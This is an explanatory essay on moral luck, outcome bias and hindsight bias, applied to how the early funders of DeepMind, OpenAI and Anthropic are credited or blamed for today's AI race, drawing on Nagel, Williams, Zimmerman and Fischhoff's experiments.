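# Moral luck and hindsight bias in judging the early funders of AI labs

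## Who paid for the early AI labs, and what are they blamed for?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic as a competitor to both. A small circle of rich individuals, investment funds and one large charitable foundation gave money to the labs or invested in them in their first years, before their commercial success was clear. Several of these early funders had warned in public that AGI might kill everyone. The labs now compete with one another, and people disagree about whether the early funders deserve blame for that or credit for seeing so early that AI would matter. They disagree partly about facts, such as what the money changed, and partly about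 an older question in moral philosophy, which is whether to judge people by what they could know when they acted or by what happened afterwards.

### The funders and the sums

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis spent a year preparing his pitch to the investor Peter Thiel, and opened it with a remark about chess. Thiel put in about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, which cites the New York Times. *DeepMind and Google* puts his share at £1.4 million of a £2 million first round, roughly equal to the dollar figure at the exchange rate of the time. Two larger rounds followed, £15 million in the winter of 2011–12 and £25 million in 2013, according to Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025).

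Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. By then Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, held 27% of the company (4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares), according to the company register analysed in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. That was more than Hassabis's 21%. It was less than the three founders' combined holding, although the article claims otherwise. Elon Musk held about 3% through a trust. The fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined only in the second and third rounds and ended with about 1%, although retellings often describe him as one of DeepMind's original backers.

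OpenAI started in late 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in announced pledges. Musk had pressed for that number, writing to his co-founders that $100 million would sound "hopeless" and offering to cover whatever others did not give, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) later published. The pledgers included Thiel, Amazon, Infosys and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy* found only $133.2 million of donations in the nonprofit's tax filings through 2021. Musk gave $38 million of that and left the board in 2018, as Daily Journal's *Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders* (2026) reports. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, committed $30 million in 2017, equal to more than a fifth of the donations in those filings.

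Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million "series A", its first large funding round, led by Tallinn. Moskovitz also took part, as did James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In 2026, Semafor's *AI industry's tight-knit leadership class reinforced* relayed a report that Hassabis, the head of a rival lab, had also been an early investor.

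Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, of $580 million, and Anthropic again listed Tallinn among the investors. FTX spent $500 million on non-voting shares. The American Bankruptcy Institute dates that purchase to 2021, although the round came about a year after the series A. These amounts are small compared with the $141 billion Anthropic has raised in total, by the tally in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The whole series A is less than a thousandth of that total.

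| Lab and date | Early funder | Amount | Form | Governance role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2011 | Peter Thiel (Founders Fund held 27% by 2014) | £1.4M of a £2M round | Equity | Board seat for Luke Nosek |
| DeepMind, 2011–13 | Jaan Tallinn's fund | About 1% of the company | Equity | Adviser or board member (accounts differ) |
| DeepMind, by 2014 | Elon Musk | About 3% of the company | Equity | None known |
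| OpenAI, from 2015 | Elon Musk | $38M | Donation | Board member until 2018 |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30M over three years | Grant | Board seat for Holden Karnofsky |
| Anthropic, May 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Schmidt and others | $124M | Equity | Tallinn took no seat |
| Anthropic, 2021–22 | FTX | $500M | Equity without votes | None known |

### What the funders got for it

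Someone who donates to a nonprofit gets no shares, no vote and no claim on later profits. While Musk was donating to OpenAI, his influence came from his board seat and from OpenAI's need for his next payment. In late 2017, by OpenAI's account, he asked for majority ownership of a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive. He withheld money during the talks, and Hoffman covered salaries. The other leaders refused his terms. Once Musk had left, his past donations gave him no say in what OpenAI did next. He later sued over its shift to a for-profit structure, and in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, without ruling on the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

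An equity investor buys part of a company. The shares gain value if the company does, and they usually carry votes, but the terms determine how much control the investor gets. Founders Fund owned over a quarter of DeepMind and had a seat on its board, but DeepMind's founders always kept a board majority. Thiel wanted the company in Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to leave it in London. FTX owned around 8% of Anthropic and had no voting rights.

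Shares, unlike donations, can also pass to new owners. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate arranged to sell $884 million of Anthropic stock, and the biggest buyer was a company with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The new holders had no duty to share Bankman-Fried's aims for the stake.

Anthropic has since further separated voting power from financial ownership. Under its plan to go public, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. Amazon and Google hold stock with full economic rights but can vote only where the law requires it, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

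Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was different again because it came with a board seat. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation stressed that it was making no investment and held no equity. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, jointly with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Unlike a donor, a director has the right to vote on who runs an organisation, but the rest of the board can outvote any one director. The foundation was wary of supplying too much of any group's budget, partly because people might then hold it more responsible for the group's conduct than it wanted to be.

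That worry suggests why the form of funding matters for blame. A funder with a board seat can go wrong both by paying and by failing to steer the lab, while a holder of non-voting stock is responsible mainly for the payment because they have no control over the lab's later decisions. Tallinn falls between these cases. He led Anthropic's first funding round and declined a board seat, but he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to represent his worries.

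### The charge, and the praise

Critics blame the early funders for starting or feeding a race. Race dynamics are competition in which each lab moves faster or takes less care because its rivals might get ahead. This can happen even if nobody involved is reckless. Suppose a lab wants six more months to test a model but expects a competitor to release a better one in three. If it waited, it would lose customers, staff and the money for its next model, so it cuts the testing short. The competitor reasons the same way about the lab and cuts its own testing short. Each additional lab near the front increases what the others stand to lose by waiting.

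OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race to build AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) quotes their charter on avoiding a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". But by OpenAI's account, Musk also thought that Google and DeepMind needed a serious competitor, and they now have several. At the end of 2025, OpenAI began a "code red" effort to keep up with Google DeepMind's Gemini model, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*.

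The philosopher Émile Torres made the case against the funders in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). In the strongest version the record supports, Tallinn and Musk funded companies that meant to build AGI even though they said it could end human life. Few ordinary investors would back such companies at the time, so without this funding the labs might have started later or not at all. Each lab then helped bring about the next. OpenAI's backers wanted a counterweight to DeepMind, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. On this view, the funders acted wrongly by their own beliefs, so a critic can blame them without sharing their fears. Torres also argues that without the people who warned about AGI, there would probably be no race to build it today.

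Tallinn partly accepts this. He told Semafor in 2023 that he had invested to "displace money that doesn't care", and that the plan had failed. When Anthropic started, he was glad to see a lab that put safety first but was also aware that "this is proliferation".

The charge fits other funders less well. Thiel told an audience in 2009 that his great fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive, so nobody can accuse him of betraying a belief in its dangers. Tallinn bought shares in Anthropic with the $25 million that Torres describes as a donation. If anything, this correction strengthens the critics' case, since Tallinn stood to gain.

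The claim that there would be no race without this money is much harder to establish, because it depends on the funders' counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without their money. Tallinn believes venture capitalists would have given Anthropic just as much. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj makes a similar complaint about the researchers who feared AI and then built it, but admits that nobody knows how things would have gone otherwise.

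Admirers credit the early funders with foresight, partly for commercial reasons. Thiel and DeepMind's other early investors made a return of 5,000% on a company with almost no revenue, at a time when, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the words "artificial intelligence" bored venture capitalists. Admirers also give some of these funders moral credit for taking the dangers of AI seriously while most educated people thought them fanciful. One of the doubters, the journalist Dylan Matthews, has since written that he got it badly wrong. Admirers argue that if somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, it was better for careful people to own and guide part of the effort. In 2023 Tallinn still rated Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading labs, and said it had delayed its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns. Torres thinks this argument for funding careful people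 is how the race began.

Both verdicts depend on the technology having worked, which no funder controlled. OpenAI says that when Musk left in 2018, he put its probability of success at zero. If he had been right, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant would look wasted, and hardly anyone would accuse OpenAI's donors of endangering the world.

### Two careless drivers

Philosophers call one of the problems here moral luck, and psychologists call the other hindsight bias. An everyday case makes them easier to distinguish. Two people drive home along the same street, each glancing down at a phone. A child runs out in front of one car, and the driver hits the child. The other driver gets home and thinks no more about it.

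When two drivers drive equally badly but only one hits a child, most people blame that driver far more. This is a case of moral luck, in which people judge someone morally for something that depended partly on factors outside that person's control. Neither driver controlled when the child would run out.

More precisely, this is resultant luck, which is luck in how a person's choice turns out. Both drivers chose to look at the phone, and only the outcomes differed. For a funder, the outcome includes whether the research succeeds and what the lab's managers do years after the money is spent.

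An ex ante judgment assesses a decision by the information and reasons available at the time. By that standard, the drivers did the same wrong. Thiel's 2011 investment would be judged by what a well-informed person could have said for and against it then.

To judge a decision ex post is to assess it by its results. Judged this way, a careless driver who injures a child has done far more wrong than an equally careless driver who hits no one. People who admire Thiel for his 5,000% return are judging ex post, and so are people who condemn OpenAI's donors because the labs are now racing.

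Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. After a car hits a child, the neighbours say anyone could have seen it coming because children are always playing on that street, though a week earlier they would have called a collision unlikely. The bias can distort people's judgments even when they sincerely try to consider only what was known beforehand, because they misremember how things looked then.

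Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the information behind it stays the same. For example, if two drivers glance at their phones and only one hits a child, some people will say that driver made the worse decision, even when they are told the exact chance of hitting a child and that it was the same for both. They know the odds, but they let the injury count against a choice that was identical to the other driver's.

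The drivers are an imperfect comparison for the funders. Everyone agrees that the drivers were careless, but much of the dispute about the funders is over whether they were. The outcome of the drivers' evening is also known, while AI is still developing, so anyone who judges its early funders by results in 2026 has only the results so far.

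## Can luck in the result change how much someone is to blame?

Two funders of AI labs, Nora and Hugh, make a closer comparison than the two drivers. In the same year, each puts $10 million into a new lab that wants to build AGI. They have read the same reports and talked to the same researchers. Both hope for a profit, and both think a lab run by careful people would make AI safer. Nora's lab loses its best researchers before it gets far, and a bigger company buys what remains. Hugh's lab makes a breakthrough, its rivals rush to catch up, and all of them cut their testing short. Suppose people eventually get hurt as a result. Many people will want to blame Hugh more than Nora, although the two made the same choice for the same reasons.

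DeepMind and Vicarious offer a real example close to this pair. Vicarious, a Californian company, started in 2010, the same year as DeepMind, and also aimed to build AI with general, human-like intelligence. Thiel's Founders Fund and Musk backed both companies, and Moskovitz also invested in Vicarious. Open Philanthropy considered Vicarious alongside OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022 for its robotics business, reportedly for about $100 million. Nobody accuses the backers of Vicarious of starting a race. The match is imperfect, because Vicarious modelled its methods more closely on the brain than DeepMind did, and a well-informed investor might have rated the two companies' chances differently.

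### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims about Nora and Hugh is plausible by itself:

1. Two people deserve the same moral assessment if they differ only in things outside their control.
2. Nora and Hugh differ only in how their labs turned out, which neither of them controlled.
3. Hugh is more to blame than Nora.

The claim about equal assessment follows from the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines this as the principle that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Everyday excuses support the principle. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her.

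Anyone who blames Hugh more than Nora has to either reject the control principle or find a difference between them that was under their control rather than due to luck.

Such a difference often exists in real life. An assassin's success is some evidence that he planned carefully and meant to kill, so it can be reasonable to think worse of him than of one who missed. Several philosophers think this explains most of the appeal of moral luck. The inference is weaker for funders than for assassins, because a race depends on the decisions of many other people over many years. It does not apply to Nora and Hugh, whose evidence and motives are identical by stipulation.

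In *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel (1979) warned against dismissing the control principle as a hasty generalisation. He argued that when people notice a new way in which someone lacked control, the lack of control itself seems to them to matter, even in cases they had not considered before. He thought the conflict came from the ordinary idea of moral judgment, and he offered no solution.

### Nagel's four kinds of luck

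Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck, and Nora and Hugh differ in resultant luck. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices a person faces. Constitutive luck is luck in temperament and abilities, such as an appetite for risk. Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what a person does, and it raises the problem of free will. Nagel wrote that if all four are reasons to withhold judgment, the area left to judge shrinks to an "extensionless point".

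Resultant luck is central to the dispute about the early funders because much of what people hold against them happened after they gave the money. According to Robert Hartman's *Accepting Moral Luck*, the most popular response to the problem of moral luck is to accept that luck in circumstances and character can affect blame, but deny that luck in results can.

Circumstantial luck matters here too, because hardly anyone had the chance to fund DeepMind. Hassabis pitched it to Thiel, and a schoolteacher who would gladly have bought the same shares has no investment to be blamed for. Nagel's own example is a man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there quietly, but who might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Nagel thought we judge people for what they actually do, and that ordinary morality would be unrecognisable if we did not.

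The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Philip Swenson's suggestion that luck in the situations people face is less unfair than it looks. Alice comes across a drowning child on a walk, and Claire meets nobody. Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of rescuing the child, and would earn 10 units of credit for the rescue or 90 units of blame for walking on. Her expected total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's. By the same reasoning, an offer of DeepMind shares would bring a chance of credit as well as a chance of blame. But someone who takes the offer and does wrong still ends up with a worse record than someone who never received one.

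### Bets whose results come later

Nagel also discussed choices made under uncertainty, which are closer to investing than driving is. He wrote that if the American Revolution had ended in a bloody defeat and harsher rule, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped bring on their compatriots. He also wrote that if Hitler had died of a heart attack after taking the Sudetenland, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs at Munich, but nobody would think of it as a great moral disaster.

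A person could believe in moral luck without having hindsight bias. Nagel argued that people can state verdicts that depend on the result before they know the result. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, on the way up the stairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. Hugh could have reasoned the same way on the day he invested, that he would have done something terrible if the lab set off a race and would have lost some money if it faded. When the race begins, he learns which verdict applies, without having to change his mind about how likely the race was.

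Nagel suggested that in cases of carelessness, overall blame is roughly the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Suppose Nora and Hugh each score 2 for fault, while Nora's outcome, a failed company, scores 1 and Hugh's, a harmful race, scores 50. Nora's blame is then 2 and Hugh's is 100. If neither was at fault, both score zero, however bad the race gets. The rule cannot be exact, because it would give zero blame to a careless driver who happens to harm no one, and Nagel thought that driver was still slightly to blame. The rule does not fit the revolutionaries either, because the result can turn a good verdict on them into a bad one. Nagel also felt drawn to the opposite view, that it is more rational to ignore later events and judge the decision by the probabilities.

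### Gauguin, and a funder like him

Bernard Williams asked instead whether success can justify a choice that nothing known beforehand could have justified. In his essay, which Information Philosopher reproduces, a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin abandons his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. The painter takes his family's claims on him seriously and cannot know whether he has the talent to succeed.

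Williams held that only success could justify Gauguin in deserting his family. Gauguin would have a basis for thinking he was justified if he became a great painter, but not if he turned out to be a poor one. No rule could settle the matter when he left. A rule permitting great artists to desert their families would be useless to him, because he did not yet know whether he was one. A rule permitting it for people convinced of their own greatness would reward self-delusion, and Williams doubted that a more cautious Gauguin could settle the question by consulting professors of art.

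The cause of a failure also matters. If an injury on the journey stops Gauguin from ever painting again, he will never find out whether he was right. Williams called this an extrinsic failure. If Gauguin paints for years and the work is no good, the failure is intrinsic to the project and proves him wrong. Intrinsic luck can also depend on another person. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and whether that was a mistake depends partly on him.

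A funder who bets on a lab is more like Anna than Gauguin, because the result depends mostly on the people who run the lab. A funder might hope that a careful lab at the front of the field will make AI safer. If the founders die in a plane crash in the first year, the money is gone, but the funder can still believe that the idea was sound. If the lab reaches the front and then rushes like everyone else, the idea itself has failed. On Williams's account, the funder would be unjustified in that case, even if every estimate was sensible at the time of funding. If the lab instead persuaded its rivals to slow down, the funder would have a justification that no research could have supplied beforehand.

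Real funders would struggle to use this defence, though. Williams limited it to projects so central to someone's life that success or failure changes the standpoint from which they look back. An investor with a hundred holdings has no such stake in one of them. Williams also discussed a trustee who gambles with children's money. The trustee has no right to take the risk, even if the children would get all the winnings, and the objection stands even if the gamble succeeds. If an AI race endangers the public, a funder who helps start one is at least as much like the trustee as like the painter.

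Nagel objected that success would not enable Gauguin to justify himself to other people, so his feelings about it need not be moral ones. Williams replied that politics often involves justified decisions that leave someone with a justified complaint. People wronged by a leader's decision may be right to reject the leader's excuse, even if the leader was right to make the decision.

In *Gauguin's lucky escape*, Gerald Lang (2018) considered six interpretations of what Gauguin's success is supposed to achieve and found problems with all of them. In the most refined one, success gives Gauguin a new outlook from which he no longer regrets his decision overall. But Lang pointed out that a painter who fails might also come to think the attempt was worthwhile, and this seems too easy a way to escape moral criticism. A funder whose lab set off a race might similarly grow proud of having been there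 at the start, but people harmed by the race would have no reason to accept that pride as a justification.

Williams partly retreated in a 1993 postscript, where he accepted that morality in Kant's strict sense has no room for luck. But he argued that morality in this sense matters less than people suppose, because it is only part of the larger question of how to live.

### The case for blaming them equally

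Immanuel Kant held that a good will has its full worth whatever it achieves, and would still shine "like a jewel" if bad luck kept it from achieving anything. Nagel thought Kant would also have said that a bad will is no better when it fails. On this view, if Nora's investment was wrong, the collapse of her lab does not make her less to blame.

Kant held that a good will uses every means in its power, so meaning well is not enough. *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, by Brian Rosebury, argues similarly that people who care about the welfare of others must also assess the circumstances and the odds, and allow for their own poor judgment in doing so. A well-meaning funder who never asked how rival labs would react has fallen short, whether or not a race follows.

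Luck also affects what people intend, which is a difficulty for Kant. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that a coughing fit can interrupt a decision just as something can deflect a bullet. If luck is a reason to ignore results when judging blame, it seems to be a reason to ignore intentions too. A Kantian can answer that control comes in degrees. Hugh did not choose his upbringing or the day the lab's founders asked him for money, but he had far more control over whether to invest than over what the lab's managers did years later.

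Judith Jarvis Thomson described two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, though by chance only one is offered one. Hartman counts Thomson among the philosophers who think that people are fundamentally to blame only for their character, which would make the judges equally bad. Nora and Hugh would be too, because the same traits led them to the same decision. But this seems to make the investment itself almost irrelevant. Someone with Hugh's recklessness and no money would be as much to blame as Hugh, while a cautious person who made one terrible investment might bear little blame. Norvin Richards, who held a related view, answered that actions still matter as evidence, since what people do is often our best guide to what they are like.

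Michael Zimmerman distinguished the scope of someone's responsibility, meaning what they are responsible for, from its degree, meaning how blameworthy they are. This distinction can account for the feeling that Hugh has more to answer for. Swenson quotes Zimmerman's example, in which George shoots and kills Henry, while Georg shoots at Henrik in circumstances as similar as possible but does not kill him. George is responsible for a death and Georg is not, but they are equally blameworthy. Likewise, Hugh is responsible for a share in a race and Nora only for a failed company, but he deserves no more blame than she does.

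A critic might object that the length of the list seems to matter, because a poisoner who kills ten people is worse than a poisoner who kills only one. Zimmerman has a good reply. The poisoner who kills ten people chose to kill that many, and she controlled that choice, whereas chance added the race to Hugh's list.

Zimmerman's treatment of circumstances is harder to accept. He argued that anyone who would freely have done what a wrongdoer did, given the same circumstances, is just as blameworthy. On this view, the schoolteacher who would have bought the DeepMind shares is responsible to the same degree as an actual buyer, even though the scope of her responsibility is zero because there is nothing she is responsible for. Any blame for the race would then extend to a great many people who never invested, perhaps including some who now condemn the funders.

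In Hartman's test of the idea, an angel tells Jan that her husband Charles would gamble away their savings if he lost his job. Charles still has the job and finds that sort of gambling repugnant. If Jan blamed him for what he would do, he would be bewildered and have nothing to apologise for. Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles is not blameworthy, though he admits that someone could in principle deserve blame that nobody is entitled to express. The objection doesn't apply to Nora and Hugh, because both did invest. So one can accept Zimmerman's distinction for results and reject his conclusion about the schoolteacher.

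Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, connect responsibility to what a person could foresee. Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light, and Brian kills a pedestrian. Cynthia also kills someone, though she drives as cautiously as possible. Brian is responsible for the death because it is the sort of thing drunk driving can cause. Arnold took the same risk and is equally blameworthy. Cynthia is not to blame at all. Foreseeability also limits what Brian is responsible for. If his victim had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, we would hesitate to hold him responsible for the millions of deaths the cure would have prevented.

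If a careful person would have seen that a new AGI lab might set off a race, and the risk was not worth taking, then Nora and Hugh are like Arnold and Brian. If nobody could have foreseen that risk, both are like Cynthia, and Hugh is no more to blame than she is.

Enoch and Marmor argue that how blameworthy someone is and which reactions to them are justified are separate questions, so they allow that people may treat Arnold and Brian differently. For instance, punishment also serves to deter others, and a crash is some evidence of how recklessly a person drove. So it could make sense to demand more of Hugh than of Nora, such as a public explanation or money for safety work, while holding that he behaved no worse.

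Critics think this leaves out the most important part of the reaction, which is that people believe the driver who kills deserves the harsher treatment he gets. Michael Moore argued that the best explanation of our stronger guilt and resentment is that those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor accept that their view requires giving up some intuitions, but they think keeping the control principle is worth it. Psychologists have also questioned how widely people share the intuition that causing harm makes someone more blameworthy.

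Enoch later compared judging people morally with judging whether their choices are rational. When a basketball coach has to pick a player to take the last shot of a tied game, whether she picks well does not depend on whether the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we can judge people morally in the same way, and have reason to, because the quality of someone's choice predicts their future conduct better than one result does. A foundation deciding whom to trust with its money would be unwise to prefer Nora to Hugh just because her lab collapsed. Williams would have disagreed about at least some choices like the coach's, since he thought success could make Gauguin's choice rational in retrospect.

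A more recent argument applies especially well to the early funders, because every lab had several backers. It concerns two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him, and in another, it took both. Theories of causation differ on which version gives each assassin the larger part in the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matt Talbert argued in 2024 that we can know how blameworthy the assassins are without settling that dispute. On his view, the size of someone's causal contribution therefore does not affect how much they are to blame. Since an outcome could affect blame only through a person's causal connection to it, Talbert concluded that the outcome does not affect blame either.

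Suppose ten investors joined Hugh's round, and the lab would have gone ahead with any seven. It is hard to say what each of them caused. Talbert thinks this affects what they are responsible for but not how blameworthy they are. If so, Tallinn's claim that venture capitalists would have given Anthropic just as much money would not excuse him merely by being true. It could still help him if he believed it on good grounds when he invested, because it would have been part of why he thought the investment did little harm. Carolina Sartorio and Sara Bernstein reject Talbert's premise. They think a larger causal contribution can make someone more responsible, so the number of other people involved can affect how much blame each deserves.

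### The case for blaming Hugh more

Philosophers who believe in resultant moral luck cannot use the feeling that Hugh is worse as evidence, because their opponents already deny that the feeling is reliable. Hartman accepts this, and in a 2017 book he argued by analogy. Three people plan a murder, and each has one chance to shoot. One sneezes and cannot pull the trigger. Another fires, but the bullet hits a bird. The last one fires and kills. Hartman thinks the person who sneezed is less to blame than the person who hit the bird, although only luck separates them. Only luck separates the person who hit the bird from the killer too, so he concludes that the killer is the most to blame.

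In the funders' version, a third investor, Ida, agreed to the same terms as Nora and Hugh, but her bank delayed the transfer until the round had closed. If Ida is less to blame than Nora because she never invested, then luck already affects blame. It would be odd if luck stopped affecting blame once the money reached the lab.

Ida may not be less to blame, however. Dana Nelkin doubts that the sneezing assassin is any better than the one who hit the bird, and someone who agrees with her can say that Ida, Nora and Hugh are equally to blame. Circumstantial luck is more convincing in a case like that of the man who moved to Argentina, who never planned any crime. But his case is much less like one in which two people carry out the same plan with different results, which weakens the analogy.

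Eduardo Rivera-López argues that we have to tolerate luck in circumstances, because otherwise we could not hold anyone responsible, but that we can reject luck in results because we can judge people without it. Hartman replies that this assumes we should accept moral luck only where we have no alternative, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. The reply seems fair, but it shows only that Rivera-López has not refuted moral luck in results, and it gives no independent reason to believe in it.

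Moore attacks the control principle itself. In the ordinary sense of the word, a gunman who hits his target controls what he is doing, even though he could not have stopped a freak wind from deflecting the bullet. Moore thinks that when we excuse people for bad luck, we usually mean that something happened far outside the normal course of events. By that test, Hugh can hardly call his lab's success a freak event, because he paid it to reach the front of AI research and it did. If successful AGI labs normally attract competitors, the race was not a freak event either, though Hugh can say that he never wanted one.

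Michael Otsuka defends a more limited kind of moral luck. He holds that people are to blame only if they could have avoided all blame, but that a worse result can make someone who has taken a wrongful risk more blameworthy. He borrows a distinction from debates about equality. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when the person could have foreseen and declined it, and brute luck is misfortune that did not come from such a gamble. A careful driver who runs over a dog has brute bad luck and is not to blame. A reckless driver who runs over a dog may be more to blame than one who gets home safely, because the dog's owner can reasonably resent him more. Hugh could have kept his $10 million, so if investing it was a wrongful gamble, the race could make him more blameworthy on Otsuka's view.

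Someone who follows Zimmerman can answer that the dog's owner has more to resent, but that this doesn't make the driver more blameworthy. Defenders of resultant luck also have to explain how much a given result adds to a person's blame, and in 1988 Steven Sverdlik doubted that they could. The problem is harder for AI labs than for drivers, because thousands of people contribute to a race, and defenders would have to work out how much extra blame each of them deserves for it.

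The positions are easier to compare if we separate the case where investing was reasonable from the case where it was careless.

| Position | Both decisions reasonable | Both decisions careless |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's account of ordinary judgment | The race may still count against Hugh | Hugh is more to blame |
| Thomson | Neither is to blame if the decision reveals no bad trait | Equally to blame |
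| Zimmerman | Neither is to blame | Equally to blame, but Hugh is responsible for more |
| Enoch and Marmor | Neither is to blame | Equally to blame, but harsher reactions to Hugh may be justified |
| Otsuka | Neither is to blame | Hugh may be more to blame |
| Hartman | His examples all involve people already at fault | Hugh is more to blame |

Most of the disagreement is about careless funders. Apart from Nagel, and Williams in his special cases, these philosophers think bad luck can at most add to blame a person already deserves. A critic who blames an early funder for the AI race therefore has to show first that the decision to fund the lab was wrong in some way.

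### The doctor and the three drugs

That raises the question of whether a decision is wrong because of the facts or because of the evidence. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Nearly everyone agrees that she should prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug for him.

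If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −1,000, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, far below the 90 for drug A. Jackson concluded that what Jill ought to do depends on the probabilities available to her. If the right act were the one with the best actual result, she would be acting wrongly by prescribing A, and she would know it. Zimmerman later defended a similar view, that our obligations depend on our evidence.

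Peter Graham, who thinks that rightness depends on the facts, replied that prescribing drug A is indeed wrong, but that a conscientious person will sometimes knowingly do a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one. Jill would deserve no blame for it. On this view, Hugh may have acted wrongly while Nora did not, even if neither is to blame. On Jackson's view, their decisions were either both right or both wrong. So a critic who says it was wrong to fund an AGI lab and a defender who says the funders did nothing wrong may mean different things by "wrong".

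Suppose a funder can back one of two new labs or pay for academic research on AI safety. One lab will stay careful as it grows, which is worth 100 to the world, and the other will set off a race, which is worth −1,000. The research is certain to be worth 20. If the funder cannot tell the labs apart, backing either has an expected value of −450, so the research is the better choice, even though backing the careful lab would do more good.

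Better information could change that. If the chance that a particular lab will set off a race is *p*, the expected value of backing it is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. This is more than 20 only if *p* is below about 7%. With these invented numbers, a funder whose evidence puts the risk at 5% should back the lab, though doing so will set off a race one time in twenty. If the evidence puts the risk at 20%, the funder should not back the lab, even though no race would follow four times out of five.

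An outsider who knows only that the race happened can use it to estimate how much risk the funder took. If a funder taking a 20% risk and one taking a 5% risk seemed equally likely beforehand, the race makes it 80% likely that this funder took the 20% risk, because 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. But for someone who already knows what evidence the funder had, the race is no further evidence that the decision was a bad one.

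## How much does knowing the result distort judgments of blame?

Everyone who judges the early funders today knows that the labs reached the front of AI research and now compete with one another. To judge the funders by what was foreseeable at the time, a critic has to set that knowledge aside and estimate how likely this outcome looked in 2011 or 2015. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s, and most of their experiments suggest that people are bad at it.

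### Overrating how likely it was

Baruch Fischhoff began this research with his doctoral dissertation. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalled how Roberta Wohlstetter's book about the attack on Pearl Harbor had influenced him. People had blamed naval commander Kimmel and President Roosevelt for missing signs of the attack, but Wohlstetter showed how hard it had been to distinguish those signs from irrelevant ones.

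In the main experiment of Fischhoff's 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of the four read something false.

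Students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. Believing that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of students who had read a result thought it had been certain.

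The rise does not prove a bias by itself, because someone who hears that the British won might reasonably conclude that they were stronger than the passage suggested. So Fischhoff gave another 80 students the results and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. In a third experiment, he asked people to guess the answers of others who had not known the results. According to a review by Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, the inflated probabilities persisted in both experiments. An ex ante judgment of a funder also requires setting aside something known, which Fischhoff's students tried to do but could not fully manage.

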